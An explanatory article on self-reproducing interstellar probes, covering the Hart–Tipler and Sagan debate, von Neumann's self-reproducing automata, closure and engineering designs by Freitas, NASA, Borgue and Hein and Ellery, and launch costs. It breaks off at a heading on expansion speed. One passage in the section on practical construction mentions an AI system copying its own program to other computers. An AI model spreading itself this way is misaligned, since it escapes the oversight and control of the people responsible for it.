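# Could self-reproducing probes take over the galaxy, and does it matter what they are made of?

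## What is a self-reproducing probe, and what would taking over the galaxy mean?

A self-reproducing probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself from the material it finds there, and launches them towards more stars. Nobody has built one. The idea grew out of mid-twentieth-century mathematics on machines that copy themselves. Astronomers and physicists have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly because the makers would have to pay for only the first few probes.

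*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) is the earliest detailed engineering sketch of such a probe, and is still a good guide to what one would have to do. It starts from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light years away. Freitas's version, which has to stop, leaves Jupiter's orbit with a mass of about 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. It takes four years to reach 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years and brakes for about four more. It then enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne package, the "seed", on the surface.

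The seed holds robots that dig ore, refine it and make parts, which they first use to enlarge the seed. Over 500 years it grows into a factory nearly 800 times as heavy. Balloon-borne plants collect fuel from the giant planet's atmosphere. The factory then takes another 500 years to build a new probe carrying its own seed, and it can build another every 500 years after that. The replication time, from a probe's arrival to the launch of its first copy, is therefore about a thousand years.

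Copying matters because there are so many stars to visit. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across and more than 10 billion years old, and it contains at least 100 billion stars. A civilisation that wanted to inspect every star with ordinary probes would have to build at least 100 billion of them. If the probes can copy themselves, it only has to build one, or a handful in case some fail. Starting from one probe, 37 doublings produce more than 100 billion.

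### Replicators and substrates

A replicator is anything, living or manufactured, that makes copies of itself which can also make copies. A bacterium is a replicator, but a car factory isn't, because it makes cars, and cars can't build factories.

A machine can depend heavily on its surroundings and still be a replicator. Some people object that a machine drawing on a store of parts is only assembling them, not reproducing. Freitas replied that human beings also need a stockroom, full of air, water and food. A replicator may also include more than the spacecraft that travels. In Freitas's design, the spacecraft can't replicate without the seed and factory, so all three together make up the replicator.

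In the argument over silicon and carbon, a replicator's substrate is its material and physical form, such as carbon chemistry for a bacterium or silicon and metal for a probe like Freitas's. Engineers sometimes use the word instead for the supplies that go into a replicator. *FYI*, an email from a participant in NASA's 1980 study of replicating systems, uses it this way, for anything from loose atoms to ready-made motors and computer chips.

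### How the debate developed

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began developing a theory of self-reproducing automata, in which a machine builds a copy of itself from a coded description. Writers now routinely call self-reproducing spacecraft "von Neumann probes", but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that he ever applied the theory to interstellar travel.

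The idea of interstellar probes had a separate origin. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed sending automated messengers to other stars, where each would park near a promising planet, listen for radio signals and repeat them back to attract attention. Freitas reports that Bracewell thought radio was the better method if civilisations were about 10 light years apart, and probes were better at about 100. Bracewell's probes did not reproduce. Freitas and Merkle credit Michael Arbib with combining probes and self-reproduction in the scientific literature, in 1974. Arbib imagined machines that build themselves from interstellar gas and spread outwards in a growing sphere, and he immediately asked what would happen if they started to mutate.

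Novelists had the idea first. A. E. van Vogt's *The Voyage of the Space Beagle* (1950) has self-replicating manufacturing plants that eventually fill a galaxy. The best-known fictional version of the fear is in Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in the 1960s and feature automated warships that cross the galaxy exterminating life. The warships do not copy themselves, but together with the shipyards that build them, they form a machine system that does. Freitas and Merkle could not establish whether Arbib had read any of this fiction.

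*An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) argues that we are probably the only civilisation in the galaxy. Hart started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He imagined colonists settling the nearest stars and their colonies sending out colonies of their own, though later retellings often replace the colonists with machines. At a tenth of the speed of light, without pauses, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Hart sorted the rival explanations of Fact A into four groups (space travel is too hard, the aliens chose not to come, they have not had time, or they came and left) and rejected them all.

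Most people meet this reasoning as the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a galaxy so large and old ought to have produced other civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked some colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) objects that Fermi was doubting whether anyone could travel between the stars, not whether aliens exist. Hart was the first to argue in print that because aliens are not here, they do not exist, and the article proposes renaming the paradox the Hart–Tipler argument. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), however, treats Hart's paper as essentially a restatement of the Fermi paradox. Opponents of NASA's search for alien signals have used the argument at least once as a reason to end the programme.

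The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler described such a probe in Tipler (1981), *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan printing of a paper that the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* published in 1980. His probe carries a universal constructor of roughly human intelligence. A universal constructor is a machine that can build any machine within its range, including a copy of itself, from a description and raw material. Tipler's would make copies from asteroids and comets, which he expected to find around practically every star, then explore the system and radio the results home. Even at the speed of chemical rockets, about three ten-thousandths of the speed of light, he thought the probes could cover the galaxy in 300 million years, which is under 3 per cent of the lowest age he allowed for the galaxy.

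Credit for the idea is disputed. Freitas and Merkle say that Tipler took it up later, in 1981, and promoted it without mentioning earlier work. Freitas is a party to the dispute, and the dates do not quite support him, because the *Quarterly Journal* received Tipler's paper in November 1979, before Freitas's own had appeared. Tipler did omit the earlier work, though, and corrected the omission thirteen years later.

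The wider debate began when Tipler (1981) published a short version of his argument, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, in *Physics Today*. The magazine printed readers' replies in March 1982. In the opening letter, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Preuss and Bolin welcomed him as a counterweight to Carl Sagan, the best-known advocate of abundant alien life. Most of the other letters criticized his argument. The radio astronomer Frank Drake thought Tipler had treated a possibility as inevitable, and doubted that anyone would pay for a mission that might accomplish something 100,000 years later. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, expected the machines to mutate. The biologist Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, noted that Tipler had replaced Hart's human-like colonists with machines because colonists are expensive to keep alive and die easily. Tipler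 (1982), in *The author comments*, replied that he had already addressed most of the objections in his longer papers.

In 1983 Sagan and William Newman published a rebuttal, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, warning that self-reproducing probes would consume the galaxy and that no sensible civilisation would therefore build them. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* revisited the argument in 2022. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, re-examined a newer claim that the probes would necessarily fail after a certain number of generations and so never get far.

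### Visiting, occupying, consuming

"Taking over the galaxy" could mean three very different things. The mildest is visiting, in which probes reach every star system but may only look around and build their successors there. Occupying means that probes control every system, so that nobody else could settle one if the probes opposed it. Consuming means that probes turn the systems' matter into more probes.

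Freitas's figures illustrate the difference between visiting and consuming. His factory has to process about 60 billion tonnes of ore to build one probe, which is less than one ten-thousandth of the mass of a moon 100 kilometres across, the sort of body he had in mind. If a probe made ten copies and then shut its factory down, it would damage only part of one small moon, and a casual observer could easily miss the damage. Consuming would mean dismantling that whole moon, then the next one, and so on.

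Writers on the subject often move from one degree of takeover to another without saying so. Tipler repeatedly writes of "exploration and/or colonisation" (in translation), as if the two came together. He moves from visiting to occupying within a sentence when he says that once a machine has arrived, whoever controls it has all the resources of the system at their disposal. Hart was more careful and limited his Fact A to occupying, since he allowed that visitors might have come in the past provided that none stayed. Benford was concerned with consuming, since he feared machines that would "gobble up the galaxy".

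These degrees require different evidence. A calculation of how soon probes could reach every star only addresses visiting. Concluding that they would occupy the galaxy also requires some reason for them to stay and keep others out. Consuming requires copying that does not stop when the work is done. Probes need not go through the degrees in order, because a runaway lineage, one that multiplies beyond the limits its makers intended, could strip a few hundred systems bare and never reach the rest.

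### Two questions in one debate

Tipler asked whether anyone else has ever sent such probes, a question about the past that observations of our own solar system can help answer. Benford's letter asked instead whether a civilisation that launched them, including ours, would endanger itself and everyone else. The headline of Science Frontiers' digest of the exchange, *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982), refers to that danger, although Tipler's article was about whether aliens exist.

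People treat the two questions as one because the danger of probes could explain their absence. Benford supposed that a wise society would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). In that case, many civilisations could share the galaxy without any of their probes reaching the solar system. Sagan and Newman reasoned similarly. But answering one question does not settle the other. We might be alone in the galaxy and still lose control of the first probe we launch. Or probes might be perfectly safe, and the solar system might have none because nobody else ever existed to build them.

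The substrate claim is relevant mainly to the danger. In its simplest form, the claim is that a machine able to build machines like itself can go on multiplying whatever it is made of. The participants in the debate mostly assumed this. Ornstein put Hart's colonists and Tipler's machines alongside the cargoes of microbes that Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel had imagined someone sending across space. All three arrive and multiply, and Hart's colonists and Tipler's machines then move on. Tipler counted people as universal constructors too, specialised for the surface of the Earth. In a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, he called human beings "just a special type of intelligent machine", one that happens to be made of organic molecules.

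Put that way, the claim is hard to dispute, because it follows almost directly from the definition of a replicator. It is also rather weak, because it doesn't specify how fast, how accurately or in what surroundings a given substrate allows copying, and a bacterium and a fusion-powered mining complex plainly differ in all three. Two replicators that multiply equally well need not be equally dangerous. The claim also doesn't support the moral conclusion that Tipler drew in the same letter, that a machine made of metal would be a person whose reproduction nobody may restrict.

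The probe must also be able to copy itself. The physicist Jonathan Katz, in his letter to *Physics Today*, granted that self-reproducing machines exist, "at least in the form we call life", and pointed out that we have a million species of them. He saw no evidence that anyone could make another sort, and wrote that no machine people had built was any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. Carbon-based life already meets the condition, but someone still has to show how a machine made of silicon and metal could build a complete copy of itself.

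## How can a machine build a complete copy of itself?

A machine that builds another machine needs a plan of its product and the tools to carry out that plan. The builder therefore seems bound to be more complicated than its product, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it. Self-reproduction looks even harder. If a machine carries a complete plan of itself, the plan is part of the machine, so it has to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever.

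Yet organisms do reproduce, and simple ones have had complicated descendants over long periods of evolution. Von Neumann tried to resolve the conflict in a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, by designing a machine that reproduces itself. He described a second version in lectures in Illinois in 1949. Those lectures and a later, more mathematical model appear in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which the logician Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death.

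### Building from a description

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir among an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. Some parts process signals. The others include girders, "muscles" that contract when they receive a signal, a part that welds things together and a part that cuts them apart. The machine catches parts as they drift into it and tests each one to identify it. If a part contracts, for instance, it is a muscle.

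The machine works from a coded description, which is also made of girders. The girders form a long chain, where a joint with an extra girder sticking out to the side stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. A chain like this can encode the steps for building any machine from the available parts. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X.

He then defined three devices:

- A, the constructor, builds X when it receives φ(X), whatever X may be.
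- B, the copier, duplicates any description without carrying out the instructions in it.
- C, the controller, switches A and B on in turn, attaches the duplicate description to the machine that A has built, and releases the result.

None of the three can reproduce itself. Together they form a machine, M, which is given its own description, φ(M). In the 1948 version, one cycle runs as follows.

| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
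|---|---|---|
| Start | M holds its own description | M + φ(M) |
| Build | A follows φ(M) and assembles a new M from loose parts | M + φ(M), and a new M with no description |
| Copy | B duplicates φ(M), symbol by symbol | M + φ(M), the new M, and a loose φ(M) |
| Attach and release | C inserts the loose φ(M) into the new M and sets it free | M + φ(M), and a second M + φ(M) |

The machine uses the description twice. A follows it as a set of instructions, and B copies it as a string of girders, without interpreting it. The copying ends the regress because the new machine gets its description from B, so φ(M) has to describe only M, not itself. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a chain of any length, much as a photocopier can copy a text in any language.

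The design isn't circular either. A, B and C have to work for every X, so an engineer could finish all three without considering M, then write φ(M) and attach it.

In the 1949 version, A uses up the description as it builds, so B has to copy it first. If B leaves only two copies, A consumes one and the offspring takes the other. The parent can never reproduce again, so the line continues without growing. Burks pointed out that a third copy fixes this, since the parent can keep it. That would let a population of interstellar probes double instead of continuing as a single chain.

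Von Neumann also considered having the machine inspect itself instead of using a description. But the machine has to prod a part to identify it, and prodding a working machine can activate it and change what is being inspected. A description is inert, so the copier can examine it without changing it. He also thought it very likely that complete self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes, though he did not prove it.

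The scheme can also copy equipment that plays no part in reproduction. If D is any other machine, M with the description φ(M + D) will build a new M, a D, and a copy of that description. In a probe, D could be a telescope or a radio transmitter.

### Which changes are inherited

Von Neumann next asked what would happen if a single element of such a machine changed at random. If the change is in the working parts of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to make a complete copy. A faulty controller, for example, might not switch on the constructor at the right moment. If the change is in D, the machine can still reproduce, and its offspring will have an undamaged D, because A builds them from the description rather than by copying the parent's body.

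A change in the description can be inherited, because A builds from the altered text and B copies it for the next generation. If the error is in the passage that describes D, the offspring and all their descendants will have a different D. If it is in the description of A, B or C, the offspring will probably be sterile. As in living things, most random mutations would be harmful, but a few would survive and be passed on.

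Damage to a machine's body can still affect its descendants in one way. A worn copier may start to make mistakes in the descriptions it duplicates, and later generations inherit those mistakes.

Natural selection acts on heritable variation, so a machine of this kind could in principle evolve. This possibility troubled Arbib and Benford, but how often it would happen depends on error rates, which von Neumann's scheme does not specify. Von Neumann said little about evolution, but he noted that machines multiplying in the same space would eventually interfere with one another, and that natural selection might then operate, under conditions he expected to be complicated.

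### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded more generally from the design that machines below a certain level of complication can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. Above that level, he said, the process can become "explosive". He measured complication crudely, by counting parts. He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the threshold, but he admitted that he had no good estimate and that nobody had yet defined complication properly.

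The number of parts needed also depends on what counts as a part. A machine assembled from ready-made motors and computers needs far fewer parts than the same machine assembled from atoms. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts as capable as whole organisms would define the problem away.

Burks's closing chapter in the 1966 book gives an example of a machine that builds something more complicated than its own body. Let U be a computer that can run any program. If M carries the description φ(M + U), it will build an M with a U attached. The extra complexity comes from the description, which somebody had to write. The example doesn't explain how a more complex description could arise without a designer, which would take mutation and selection.

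Copying alone does not require millions of parts either. Von Neumann conceded that a growing crystal reproduces itself on any naive definition, and suggested excluding crystals by requiring that a self-reproducing system be capable of heritable mutation. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, described an even simpler case, a grid in which a cell switches on whenever one of its neighbours is on, so a single "on" cell copies itself into the cells around it. To exclude such trivial cases, Burks required that the machine also be able to perform any computation. Because copying alone is easy, the Binghamton University lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* treat the threshold as the minimum for evolution by natural selection.

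A probe has to be much more capable than a crystal, but it only has to build copies of itself. The universal constructor in Tipler's probe would be enough for self-reproduction, but it isn't logically necessary.

### The cellular automaton

The reservoir model was hard to make rigorous because it needed exact rules for how a moving part finds, grips and joins another. Freitas and Merkle relate that in the late 1940s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the reservoir with a regular grid of cells. Von Neumann developed the idea into what is now called a cellular automaton.

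His grid is an endless sheet of squares, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, a square's next state depends only on its present state and those of the four squares that share an edge with it. One state is blank, twenty carry and combine signals, and the remaining eight are intermediate stages that a blank square passes through as it becomes a working one. The same rule applies everywhere, so a "machine" is just a region of the grid in a particular pattern of states.

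Nothing in the grid can move. Burks observed that shifting an object requires copying it to the new place and then destroying the original. The machine therefore builds by sending signals. It extends an arm, made of two lines of signal-carrying cells, into a blank region. Pulses travel down the arm and set the cells at its tip to the states listed in the description, two rows at a time, as the arm draws back. The new machine has to stay inactive until it is complete, because it could otherwise interfere with its own construction. When it is finished, the parent sends a pulse that starts it.

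In von Neumann's coding, a machine that fits in a rectangle of α by β grid cells needs a description at least 2αβ + 12 cells long, which is too long to fit in the rectangle. A machine 100 cells square, for example, would have at most 10,000 cells, but its description would have at least 20,012. Von Neumann's solution was to put the description on a tape that extends outside the rectangle, and the machine copies the tape separately.

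Von Neumann stopped work on the manuscript in 1953 with the design unfinished, and Burks supplied the missing steps. The completed proof shows that some pattern of cells can build any machine that starts out inactive, given a description of that machine, and that the pattern reproduces itself when given its own description. No one had a working version until 1994. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes that version, which Pesavento made with Renato Nobili, using a slightly extended set of rules to keep the design small. The machine scans its tape several times, to find where the new tape should go, to measure the tape's length, to copy it, and finally to build the new machine.

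The proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible and that a machine can pass on its full complexity. It doesn't show that a machine in the physical world could find ore, refine it and assemble parts. Von Neumann said that by starting with finished parts he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He left fuel and force out of the reservoir model, and the grid contains no matter, since a blank cell becomes a component when it receives the right signals. The scheme doesn't depend on what the parts are made of, but it assumes that suitable parts exist. The proof therefore doesn't resolve Katz's doubt about manufactured replicators.

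The grid is also unrealistically orderly. Its cells never fail, and the space around the machine has to be empty, because meeting another active machine can cause unpredictable malfunctions. Pesavento concluded that machines this rigid and intolerant of faults are poor models of living beings.

### The comparison with a living cell

In the 1948 lecture, von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material. This was five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner describes von Neumann's components as part of the history of DNA and self-replication.

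In present-day terms, a cell's DNA is the description. The enzymes that copy it, chiefly DNA polymerases, do B's job, and ribosomes, the molecular machines that link amino acids into proteins, do much of A's. The cell uses its DNA twice, as von Neumann's machine uses φ(M). The polymerases copy it letter by letter, whatever it codes for, and the ribosomes translate it into proteins, working from temporary RNA copies. The DNA also encodes the polymerases and the components of the ribosomes, just as φ(M) describes A and B. The cell's descendants can inherit a change in its DNA, but they normally don't inherit damage to a protein.

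The match is inexact, however. A ribosome makes only proteins, and the cell needs many of those proteins to make its fats, sugars and other molecules, so the true counterpart of A is most of the cell. Control is spread over many chemical reactions, rather than held by a single controller that switches between building and copying. A growing bacterium builds proteins and copies its DNA at the same time.

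Von Neumann's machine builds its offspring from scratch, whereas a cell grows and divides. Each daughter cell therefore inherits part of the parent's body, including a share of its membrane and a stock of working ribosomes, without which the daughter's DNA would be useless.

Another difference, which he pointed out himself, is that φ(M) completely describes the machine, while a gene probably contains only general cues. The organism develops from these cues in surroundings that supply the rest. He thought this simplification was very important but did not try to reproduce it.

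Cells also make most of their own parts. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on little more than sugar and mineral salts, from which it makes all the amino acids its ribosomes need. Von Neumann's machine, by contrast, would stop reproducing when the reservoir ran out of ready-made muscles.

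## Could anyone build one in practice?

A probe that arrives at another star has to make its own parts, using the rock, ice, gas and starlight it finds there, because there are no ready-made ones. Whether it can do so depends on its closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply without outside help. To keep copying itself from star to star, a probe needs complete closure, because nobody will be there to deliver whatever is missing.

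### What a complete copy requires

In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) ask whether an automated factory can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it uses. The factory also needs energy and information.

The local rock has to contain every element in the design, in a form that the factory can extract. By Freitas and Merkle's count, Freitas's starship contains 84 elements, because he based the parts he couldn't specify on what American industry consumed in the mid-1970s. Some of those elements are rare, so his factory has to dig about 100,000 tonnes of rock for every tonne of probe, not counting fuel. He suggested that a design with fewer exotic elements could cut the mass or the replication time by a factor of ten or more.

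To test for closure of parts, Freitas and Merkle imagine taking the whole factory apart and asking whether it could make every part. The list of parts can be very long. They say a modern jet aircraft has more than 200,000 different ones.

Freitas's mature factory would run on about 5,000 megawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It would have to build its own power plants, compact fusion reactors of a kind that nobody has yet built. The seed would land without any of these reactors and start on 412 megawatts from power sources salvaged from the craft that brought it.

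The instructions for building a probe are easier to carry than they used to be. Freitas estimated that a description of the probe, seed and factory would take about 9 trillion bits. Six copies would have needed 54 tonnes of magnetic storage in 1980, but would now fit on six ordinary hard drives. However, no description written before launch can anticipate every asteroid the probe might find. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) identifies adapting the design to the resources of each star system as the main challenge for the probe's AI.

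Closing one gap in what a factory can make tends to open others. Suppose a factory can make everything except precision bearings. It needs a machine that grinds steel balls to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre. That machine itself needs precision bearings, computer chips to control it and gauges to check its work. The NASA team proposed finding such gaps, closing them and checking the enlarged system, repeating this until no gaps remained.

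A fairly simple machine can shape most frames, brackets and housings, including most of its own. Chips are the hardest parts to make because they require extremely pure silicon, dozens of other materials and patterns accurate to a few nanometres. The machine that prints the finest of those patterns has about 100,000 parts and weighs more than the seed that the NASA team wanted to land on the Moon.

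Freitas and Merkle use the term "vitamin parts" for components that a replicator cannot make and must get from outside. These parts may weigh very little, so a closure figure based on mass can mislead. A machine that makes 99 per cent of its own weight, but no chips, stops reproducing when the supply of chips runs out. Designers could also withhold vitamin parts on purpose, to keep a replicator from multiplying.

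### The main designs

On paper, Freitas's starship has complete closure, meaning that it can make all its own parts, including computer chips. It does this with many different machines that can replicate only together. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes such probes in general the same way. Freitas's factory has thirteen kinds of machine, including miners, chemical refineries, balloon-borne fuel plants and 7,700 repair robots. Much of its work is replacing machines that wear out. Each fuel plant lasts about 19 years, so the factory has to build 560 of them to keep about 21 running for 500 years.

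The factory is worth building because the seed is so small. Freitas calculated that the seed would take 390,000 years to build a starship directly. If it first doubles its own mass about every 50 years, it grows into a factory that can build one in 500 years.

The need to make computer chips nearly made Freitas's plan unworkable. He estimated how much robots could produce from the productivity of heavy industry and chip plants in his day, replacing each worker with a one-tonne robot. On those figures, a robot doing heavy work produces more than a thousand times as much mass per second as one making chips. The seed would have needed about 709 tonnes of robots to make chips and about the same again to assemble the circuits, but its total planned mass was 443 tonnes.

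Freitas's solution was to put half of a much smaller allotment of robots to work on computers at once. The other half would spend 267 years copying themselves as ordinary heavy machinery, then reorganise as electronics robots. This reduced the starting mass to 82.5 tonnes of robots for making parts and 82.5 tonnes for assembling them. But the plan works only if the modules that make hull plates can be rearranged into a chip plant, which Freitas assumed but did not demonstrate. He offered the design as a sign that such a probe was plausible, not as a blueprint, and assumed technology about ten times better than in 1980.

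The NASA study had an easier goal. Its team wanted to land a 100-ton seed on the Moon and have it grow into a factory that could make both goods and more factories, using only local resources and established processing methods. Engineers on Earth could reprogramme the factory remotely and improve later copies, so it would not need to handle every unexpected problem automatically. The team described the problem of closure as "conceptually resolved", but nobody has built the factory.

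In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) asked how much of itself a small spacecraft could copy with existing or near-term technology. Their probe would weigh about 70 kilograms, with a central section about the size of a very large suitcase and 18 square metres of solar panels. A robotic arm collects metallic powder from one type of asteroid and carbon-rich material from another, and the probe mixes them into a "metal clay". A 5-kilogram printer squeezes out the clay in layers, and heat burns off the binder and fuses the metal. The arm then assembles the finished parts.

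Chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, optics and wiring come from Earth, so the first probe leaves with a stock of them for its copies. Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could make about 70 per cent of its own mass, or 47 kilograms, but 45 of those kilograms are mining and printing equipment. Each copy still needs 23 kilograms from Earth, only 2 kilograms less than the mass of a conventional probe that did the same exploring without copying itself. The 70 per cent estimate is probably too high, because it counts all of the mining and printing equipment as locally made, even though the design brings that equipment's wiring and electrical parts from Earth.

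They calculate that the self-copying version becomes cheaper to launch than a fleet of conventional probes after about 17 replications. At 75 per cent closure, it would take about 7.

Incomplete closure also prevents the growth that makes self-reproducing probes interesting. Each new probe uses up some of a fixed stock of imported parts, so the stock limits how many probes can be built. Even 99 per cent closure would not be enough, because each copy of a 70-kilogram probe would still need 0.7 kilograms of parts from home, or 70 million tonnes for 100 billion copies.

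Borgue and Hein's probe couldn't leave the solar system, because it runs on sunlight and asteroids contain too little uranium and thorium to make nuclear power practical. They didn't say how long the probe would take to replicate. They concluded that a partly self-replicating probe could fly within ten years, but that full self-replication was not feasible with the AI and 3D printing of the time. They doubted that AI could run a large mining and manufacturing complex unaided. That part of their assessment is the most likely to be out of date, because AI has advanced much further since 2020 than asteroid mining has. Even with better software, full self-replication would still require a chip plant.

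### Designing without chips

Another approach is to design a machine that doesn't need chips. The space roboticist Alex Ellery argues for one in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022). In his introduction to the same journal issue, *The prospect of von neumann probes*, he identifies electric motors and vacuum tubes as the key components. Motors can drive anything that moves, from a drill to a 3D printer. Vacuum tubes can switch signals, so they can form a computer, as they did before transistors.

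Ellery proposes to 3D-print both from a short list of materials, using a single electrochemical process to extract the metals and a few extra steps to prepare the minerals. Freitas started with the materials of American industry and asked how to extract them all. Ellery instead restricts the design to materials that are easy to extract. His propulsion system also fits this approach, because the free-electron lasers that push its large sail are high-power vacuum-tube devices.

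Ellery thinks such machines are an inevitable economic development, because whoever builds one or two gets exponential growth. He also points to work already under way. His group has extracted aluminium from imitation lunar soil and 3D-printed it into working hardware, according to *Cosmic Clue*, an article about his research. This is progress, but nobody has yet produced a machine that mines, refines, prints and assembles a copy of itself.

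Giving up chips also means giving up a lot of computing power. ENIAC, completed in 1945, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a large room, while a current processor can have tens of billions of transistors. A network of tubes can in principle perform any computation, but it could still be too slow or too large to run a mine. Borgue and Hein thought a fully self-replicating probe would need something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. Ellery's design makes the parts easier to manufacture but the computing much harder, so "imminent" seems too strong.

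### What a launch would cost

In the exchange of letters that Preuss and Bolin began in *Physics Today* in 1982, Drake and Tipler gave very different estimates of the cost of sending a probe to another star, mainly because they assumed different speeds.

Drake thought a mission would have to produce results within about a century to get funded, which implies a speed of about a tenth of the speed of light. He estimated the craft's kinetic energy at about 10²¹ joules. If 10 per cent of the energy spent on making and burning the fuel went into moving the craft, the launch would take 10²² joules, about as much as the United States produced from all sources in 100 years.

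Tipler replied that he had assumed a speed of 30 kilometres per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a craft a thousand times slower needs only a millionth of the energy, and chemical rockets are enough. The probe would carry a payload of 1,000 tons and use its engines to stop in the outer part of the target system, among the comets and asteroids. Fully fuelled, it would weigh 10,000 times as much as its payload if it left from the outer solar system, or 100,000 times if it left from the Earth's surface. At the price of petrol, the fuel would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars.

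Tipler's cost estimate is essentially the price of the fuel, which he argued would dominate the cost. It leaves out the work of inventing a universal constructor, which nobody knew how to build. At 30 kilometres per second, a probe would also take more than 40,000 years to reach even the nearest star.

For the faster probe, Tipler accepted Drake's energy figure but thought Drake had overestimated the cost by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He argued that fuel for a series of thermonuclear explosions would provide energy much more cheaply than the power stations that supply industry. His own estimate was still 10¹⁴ dollars, about the same as Freitas's estimate for his starship and roughly thirty times the annual output of the American economy in 1982. Tipler expected the price to fall to 10¹¹ dollars within 400 years if raw materials kept getting cheaper relative to wages. A civilisation spread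 across a whole solar system might then afford the probe as easily as we could afford a project costing between 1 and 100 billion dollars.

A fast probe was unaffordable in 1982 on either man's figures, but a slow one was affordable if people were willing to wait. Michael Gerver, a fusion researcher, doubted that they would be, writing in the same exchange that it was hard enough to get people to spend 30 billion dollars on projects likely to produce results in 10 or 20 years.

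A solar sail may be a better way to travel slowly. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, describes a proposal by the physicist Gregory Matloff for an aluminium sail 20 nanometres thick. After passing close to the Sun, it could reach about 300 kilometres per second, or a light year every thousand years. But a sail that thin can't carry much for its size. It would have to be about 135 kilometres on each side just to weigh as much as Tipler's 1,000-ton payload. The cost of a launch therefore depends heavily on how small a self-copying factory can be.

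### Turning rocks into rockets

Katz thought Tipler had skipped the hard part. He wrote that the whole argument rested on our being able to build machines "capable of turning rocks into rockets".

Dyson was more confident. In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil* (2002), a reprint of a 1972 lecture, he assumed that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the twenty-first century. The machines would be made of iron, aluminium and silicon, and would multiply on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids using only sunlight and rock. Katz distrusted forecasts that looked a century ahead, because the forecaster would not be around to be proven wrong. He compared self-reproducing machines to antigravity, which people had also predicted for more than a century.

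The antigravity comparison is weak, since living things already show that physics allows self-reproduction. Katz's point about size is much stronger. The only system known to turn rocks into rockets is an industrial society, which includes people, and nobody knew how small one could be. Katz supposed that Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who advocated space colonies, might guess 100 people, but he himself preferred 100,000. This is the closure problem for a whole economy, and it remains unsolved.

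Existing hardware still depends on finished parts made by somebody else, as von Neumann's machine did. Borgue and Hein found that the robots that had copied themselves did so by joining prefabricated modules. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print many of its own plastic parts, but a person has to buy its motors and electronics and assemble it. The Japanese company Fanuc has run factories where robots build other robots for long stretches with nobody present, but suppliers still deliver the materials and components, and people still design the robots and maintain the factories.

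Elon Musk nevertheless claimed in February 2026 that Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his company Tesla, would become the first "Von Neumann machine", or self-reproducing machine. In June, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, asked whether SpaceX should build a von Neumann probe. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first one. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) presented the reply as a plan. In the quoted words, however, Musk predicts what the first probe will consist of but does not commit SpaceX to building it.

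Robots like Optimus would mainly supply labour. If they became as capable as skilled workers, they could replace the people in Katz's smallest possible colony. The colony would then need much less, because it wouldn't have to provide food, air and housing. But the robots would still need mines, refineries and chip plants, and they would also have to make the chips, motors and bearings for their own bodies.

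Software can copy itself much more easily than a factory can. A computer worm, or an AI system that transfers its own program to another computer, is a replicator and may need only minutes to make a copy. But it does only the work of von Neumann's copier, B, because people have already built the computer that will run the copy and they supply the electricity. The software therefore has almost no closure of materials, parts or energy. A factory that copies itself from ore must also do the work of the constructor, A. Capable software might one day run such a factory, but until the factory can make its own chips, the software can spread only to computers that people have built.

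## How fast could the probes fill the galaxy?

The time that a probe with complete closure and its descendants would take to cross the galaxy depends on both their cruising speed and how long they stop at each star to build the next generation. These stops make the expansion front, the outer edge of the region the probes have reached, move more slowly than the probes do.

### The speed of the front

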